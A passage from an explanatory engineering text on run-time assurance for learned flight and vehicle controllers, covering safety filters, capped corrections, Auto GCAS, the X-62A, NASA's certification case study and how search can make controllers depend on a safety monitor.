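With γ = 1 and a speed of 20 m/s, the vehicle may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² at 60 metres from the wall. At 53.3 metres it may no longer accelerate, and at 40 metres it must brake at 4 m/s² or more. This filter intervenes earlier and more gently than the switch, and a larger γ would make it intervene later. The formula assumes continuous control, so a computer that updates in steps needs extra margin.

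Two of the searches described earlier used simple filters. The steel-mill simulator gave each program a list of permitted reductions, and the traffic simulator offered only phases without crossing traffic.

### Capping a learned correction

A third arrangement keeps a conventional controller in charge at all times and lets the learned part add only a small correction. The engine governor with gains 4.0 and 2.3 shows how a designer could choose the cap on that correction. As calculated earlier, adding any amount between −0.05 and 0.05 to its throttle setting can shift the speed by at most 1.7 per cent. The effect is proportional, so a cap of 0.14 keeps the shift below 5 per cent even if every correction is in the worst direction.

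A cap also limits how much the learned part can help. If a sudden fault calls for a correction of 0.3, a cap of 0.14 allows less than half of it. *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) describes a similar trade-off when designers limit the numbers that an adaptive controller learns. Without limits, these numbers can keep growing even while the disturbance and the commands stay within bounds. Limiting them makes the controller more robust, but it then follows commands less closely. The controller may still become unstable if the aircraft's behaviour changes substantially, which is a serious drawback when it is meant to cope with damage.

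### The record so far

| Project | Arrangement | What the protection surrounds | Exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's F-15 | correction added to a conventional controller | neural network that learned in flight | piloted research flights, mid-2000s | flew, but the programme met pilot-induced oscillations |
| Auto GCAS | monitor that switches | human pilot | over 600 F-16s, in service since 2014 | 11 or 12 F-16s saved |
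| X-62A | learned agents, with pilots on board who could take over | neural networks from reinforcement learning | 21 test flights, 2022 to 2023 | flew mock dogfights without a safety takeover |
| NASA's certification case study | monitor that switches | automatic landing software | study on paper | about 4 per cent fewer software assurance activities |
| York engine framework | limits on each controller and a check against an engine model | fuzzy-neural controllers, revised by a genetic algorithm | simulated engine | a concept and an outline safety argument |

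Only the York framework uses evolution. The F-15 and X-62A used other kinds of learning, and the remaining two projects did not depend on learning.

Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, describe an F-15 controller in which a neural network added commands to help the pilot after damage or a control-surface failure. They say an adaptive controller nearly always needs a supervisory program that does not adapt. NASA tested the idea in flight by simulating failures, such as a tail surface stuck in one position. Nguyen reports that the programme encountered pilot-induced oscillations, in which a pilot's corrections arrive too late and make the aircraft swing further. A cap on the network's commands would not necessarily prevent this, because the oscillation involves the pilot as well as the controller. Nguyen also noted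 in January 2018 that no adaptive flight control software had been certified for commercial airspace.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the wall rule to an aircraft approaching the ground. It predicts the aircraft's path from navigation data, performance figures and a digital map of the terrain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the recovery begins at the last moment, once the software predicts an imminent collision. The system then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, unless the pilot overrides it.

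*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) opens with an account of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saving a student's F-16. An instructor in another aircraft saw the F-16 diving and radioed "Two recover!" as it passed 9,000 feet. Auto GCAS took over around his third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin describes a student who lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre and came round during the automatic recovery.

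The published counts differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) repeats the higher figures. People can also disagree about what counts as a save. The EurAsian Times reports that the Air Force Safety Center attributes three F-22 recoveries to that aircraft's version of the software, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one, from 2020.

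According to Lockheed Martin, flight tests of Auto GCAS on an F-16D began in 2009, about five years before the system entered service. AFRL says that it can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a sound aircraft into the ground, and that such crashes cause three-quarters of F-16 deaths. Even if the true figure is several points lower than 98 per cent, pilots are much safer than before.

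Auto GCAS was also easier to justify than protection for a learned controller would be. Pilots were already occasionally crashing F-16s, so a recovery system that worked most of the time reduced an existing risk. A company that installs an unproven learned controller because a monitor is available adds a new risk, which the monitor must then reduce to the certified level. Auto GCAS is therefore strong evidence that an automatic takeover can work in service, but little evidence of how often a learned controller would need one.

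Automatic takeover systems are becoming more common. The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to Super Hornets and Growlers. In civil aviation, Garmin's Autoland can land an aircraft when the pilot is unable to. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) counts more than 15 aircraft models with the system. It lists only one recorded activation in a real emergency, which succeeded, and this is encouraging but not enough to establish a failure rate.

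The **X-62A** is a modified F-16 that can run experimental flight software. Here the roles are reversed, and people stand ready to take over from the machine. DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced in 2024 that agents trained by reinforcement learning had flown the aircraft in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Pilots on board could switch the agents off but did not need to during the dogfights. The programme made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Being able to revise software this quickly is a major attraction of a trusted fallback, but 21 flights are far too few to show that dangerous commands are rare.

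Engineers have since worked on replacing some of this human supervision with a filter. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes control barrier functions on the same aircraft. This extends the method beyond small robots and simulations to a full-size jet, but the paper is about the filter, so it is not evidence that any particular learned controller is reliable.

*Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), a NASA case study, gives the clearest estimate of how much certification work run-time assurance saves. It works through the certification of a hypothetical electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically, based on a reference design from Uber's air-taxi team. Complex software would land the aircraft automatically. A monitor would switch to simpler controls that a highly trained pilot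 could use if the aircraft approached an unsafe state, such as vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift.

The simple controls and the monitor would need a high assurance level, but the automatic landing software could have a low one. The researchers counted the activities required by DO-178C and its supplement on model-based development.

| | Conventional approach | Run-time assurance | Reduction |
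|---|---|---|---|
| Software activities, small-aeroplane rules | 880 | 848 | 3.6% |
| Software activities, stricter rules | 1,024 | 983 | 4.0% |
| Aircraft and system activities, both cases | 110 | 110 | none |

These are counts of tasks and do not measure how long each takes. Peterson and colleagues expect defining the monitor's boundaries to require "substantial effort" and recommend a further study to measure it. That effort could easily cancel a 4 per cent saving.

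The researchers expect a larger benefit when developers update the landing software. If the monitor and baseline controller stay the same, nobody has to verify them again, which the researchers suggest could reduce verification work by up to a factor of seven. They did not test this on a real project. The estimate is still relevant to controllers found by search, because the evidence for the monitor and baseline controller would remain valid even if a new search produced a completely different program.

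**The York engine framework.** In *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues wanted an engine controller that could respond to unexpected conditions. Their earlier work had placed fixed limits on controllers that combined fuzzy rules with neural networks, but a limit that is sensible in normal flight can be dangerous in an emergency. In their example, the normal objectives include a 6.6 per cent margin against compressor surge (a violent disturbance of the airflow) and a turbine-blade temperature of 813 °C. When the aircraft must avoid a collision, these change to 1 per cent and 1,730 °C, because a collision would be more dangerous than engine damage.

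The proposed framework would revise the limits in flight. A multiobjective genetic algorithm would then search for suitable rules for all the controllers together, starting from a stored catalogue of solutions to save time. A separate check would run each proposal through an engine model and reject any that carried too much risk. Other functions would smooth the change from the old controller to the new one, since a sudden jump in the command could damage the engine.

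Kurd and colleagues illustrated the check with a computer model of a Rolls-Royce engine, but had yet to develop much of the framework. They acknowledge that checking every proposal takes time and depends heavily on the accuracy of the model. A search that needed 1,000 checks of a hundredth of a second each would take ten seconds, which may be too long to avoid a collision. A more cautious design would run the searches on the ground and store the verified results, as in gain scheduling, but it could not produce a new response to an unforeseen fault.

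### The standard for run-time assurance

An industry standard describes how to build such systems. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269-21, sets out an architecture for using functions that were not developed to traditional aerospace standards. It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to establishing safety entirely at design time. The 2017 edition was for unmanned aircraft, but the title of the 2021 edition, which ASTM still listed as active in 2026, refers to aircraft systems in general.

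Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the reasons for the standard's second revision. The group includes engineers from the FAA, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, so the method has support beyond university laboratories. To get an aircraft certified, a developer using the standard architecture must still persuade the authority that the chosen boundaries and baseline controller are safe for that aircraft.

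Aircraft certification already recognises a similar division in ordinary equipment. Peterson and colleagues cite FAA guidance about an aircraft with both electronic and mechanical brakes. The aircraft normally uses the electronic brakes because they perform better, although they do not meet every requirement. The mechanical brakes are the backup in daily use, but they are the primary system for certification because they satisfy the safety rules.

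### How much assurance does the learned part still need?

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers. Peterson and colleagues go further, arguing that even a learned controller's output becomes trustworthy once a trusted monitor has checked it. This is true only for the dangers the monitor checks for. A monitor that prevents collisions with a wall will accept a vehicle that never moves, just as the proofs for the steel-mill programs held for a controller that stalled.

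The learned part also affects how reliable the protection has to be. Suppose that, without protection, it would cause a catastrophe once in 1,000 hours. To reach the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the monitor, its sensors and the baseline controller together may fail on only one in a million of those occasions:

10⁻³ · 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹

For equipment that acts on demand, the strictest level in IEC 61508 extends only to one failure in 100,000 demands. With protection that good, the learned controller would have to cause danger no more than once in 10,000 hours. Engineers could support that claim with 30,000 failure-free hours of representative testing, instead of the three billion needed without protection. Run-time assurance therefore greatly reduces the evidence required for the learned part, but some is still necessary. Developers should recheck the rate after each update, because a new version may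 need the protection more often.

#### Sensors and the baseline controller

Most of the remaining work concerns the assumptions behind the switching rule. In the vehicle example, modest changes to these assumptions shift the threshold considerably.

| Assumption at a measured speed of 20 m/s | Switching distance |
|---|---|
| Original example | 36.4 m |
| Speed may read 0.5 m/s too low and distance 1 m too high | 39.1 m |
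| Brakes take an extra 0.5 s to respond | 46.5 m |
| Wet surface reduces braking to 4 m/s² | 53.5 m |

If the designers assumed a dry surface and the vehicle met a wet one, it could hit the wall at 11.7 m/s even though the monitor switched as specified. The designers therefore have to verify the brakes and sensors as carefully as the monitor's code. Auto GCAS needs similar checks because, according to AFRL, it relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. An error in either could make the system pull up too late or when it didn't need to.

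Peterson and colleagues treat all information entering the protected function as trusted, so developers must show by other means that it can be trusted. Adding a second sensor helps if its failures are independent of the first sensor's. Two sensors that share a power supply or misread the same wet surface provide less protection than two that fail independently.

Boundaries are also harder to define when several quantities interact. Kurd and colleagues report that safety engineers found it impractical to work out detailed limits for controllers with many inputs. However complicated the controller is, a monitor can guard against hitting the ground or a wall by checking a few simple quantities, such as height and speed. Dangers such as engine surge are harder to catch this way because they depend on several conditions inside the engine that sensors may not measure directly.

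#### States without a safe fallback

In some states, the baseline controller can no longer prevent a collision. At 20 m/s the vehicle needs 33.3 metres to stop, so if an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead, the vehicle will hit it at 6.3 m/s even with the baseline controller in charge. The monitor has to keep the vehicle out of such states, which is possible only if the designers have allowed for obstacles that appear suddenly. They could, for example, limit the speed to 10 m/s wherever this might happen. This would reduce the switching distance to 9.9 metres, but every journey through such places would take longer.

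Aircraft have fewer simple fallbacks because they can't stop in the air. In NASA's case study, the fallback depends on a highly trained pilot who knows how to handle the switch. Peterson and colleagues expect air-taxi companies to later employ pilots with much less training. The fallback would then no longer be safe, and the automatic software would need either a high assurance level itself or another verified baseline controller. The researchers suggest that companies could use flight data from the early years to support that certification.

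#### The cost of frequent switching

A cautious monitor may intervene so often that the learned controller contributes little. *Learning When to Act* (2026) measured this in simulations of a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a quadrotor drone. The learned controllers chose each command and how long to wait before sending the next one, since longer waits reduce communication. In one variation, the waiting time was fixed and the controller learned only the command. On the pendulum, the monitor then intervened in 80.6 per cent of steps, so the hand-built baseline controller issued most of the commands.

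Designers can delay intervention until the last safe moment. Auto GCAS does this, acting later than a human pilot would, so that it interferes as little as possible with deliberate low flying. Pilots would probably switch off a system that often interrupted them. Needless interventions remain a concern, and *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) proposes barrier functions to avoid them.

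Developers can also search for a better switching rule. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines reinforcement learning with calculations of which states the plant can reach. This might let the learned controller operate for longer. But the monitor is the part everyone has to trust, so developers should verify a learned switching rule as rigorously as a handwritten one.

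#### Searches that come to rely on the monitor

If the monitor is active during a search, candidates can earn high scores for work that the monitor does. Suppose the score rewards the vehicle for getting close to the wall quickly without hitting it. A candidate that always accelerates will do well, because the monitor brakes for it every time. As with the overspeed cut-off described earlier, a penalty for length would then favor candidates without a braking rule. The winner might be unable to stop without the monitor.

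*Learning When to Act* compares the results of the complete system with those obtained after disabling the monitor's interventions and the penalty for triggering them.

| Simulated task | Average wait with the monitor | Average wait without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Cart and pole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Quadrotor | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

Without the monitor and penalty, the controllers had to send commands more often, and one measure of how far the system strayed roughly doubled for the cart and tripled for the quadrotor. The researchers explain that the monitor guides the controller during training and provides a "hard safety floor" that the controller can exploit in use. These results show that a monitor can improve performance, and that a controller's good score may depend on having one. Because the researchers removed the monitor's interventions and the penalty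 together, the figures do not show how much each contributed.

A designer can discourage this dependence by subtracting points for every intervention, or by switching the monitor off in some simulated trials. A very large penalty, however, could produce a controller that stays so far from every boundary that it is of little use. Final test results should include the score with and without the monitor, and how often the monitor intervened. Random variation between training runs can hide the effect, so one comparison is not enough. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), a useful model for such tests, trained 880 agents and averaged the results for each combination of methods over ten random seeds.
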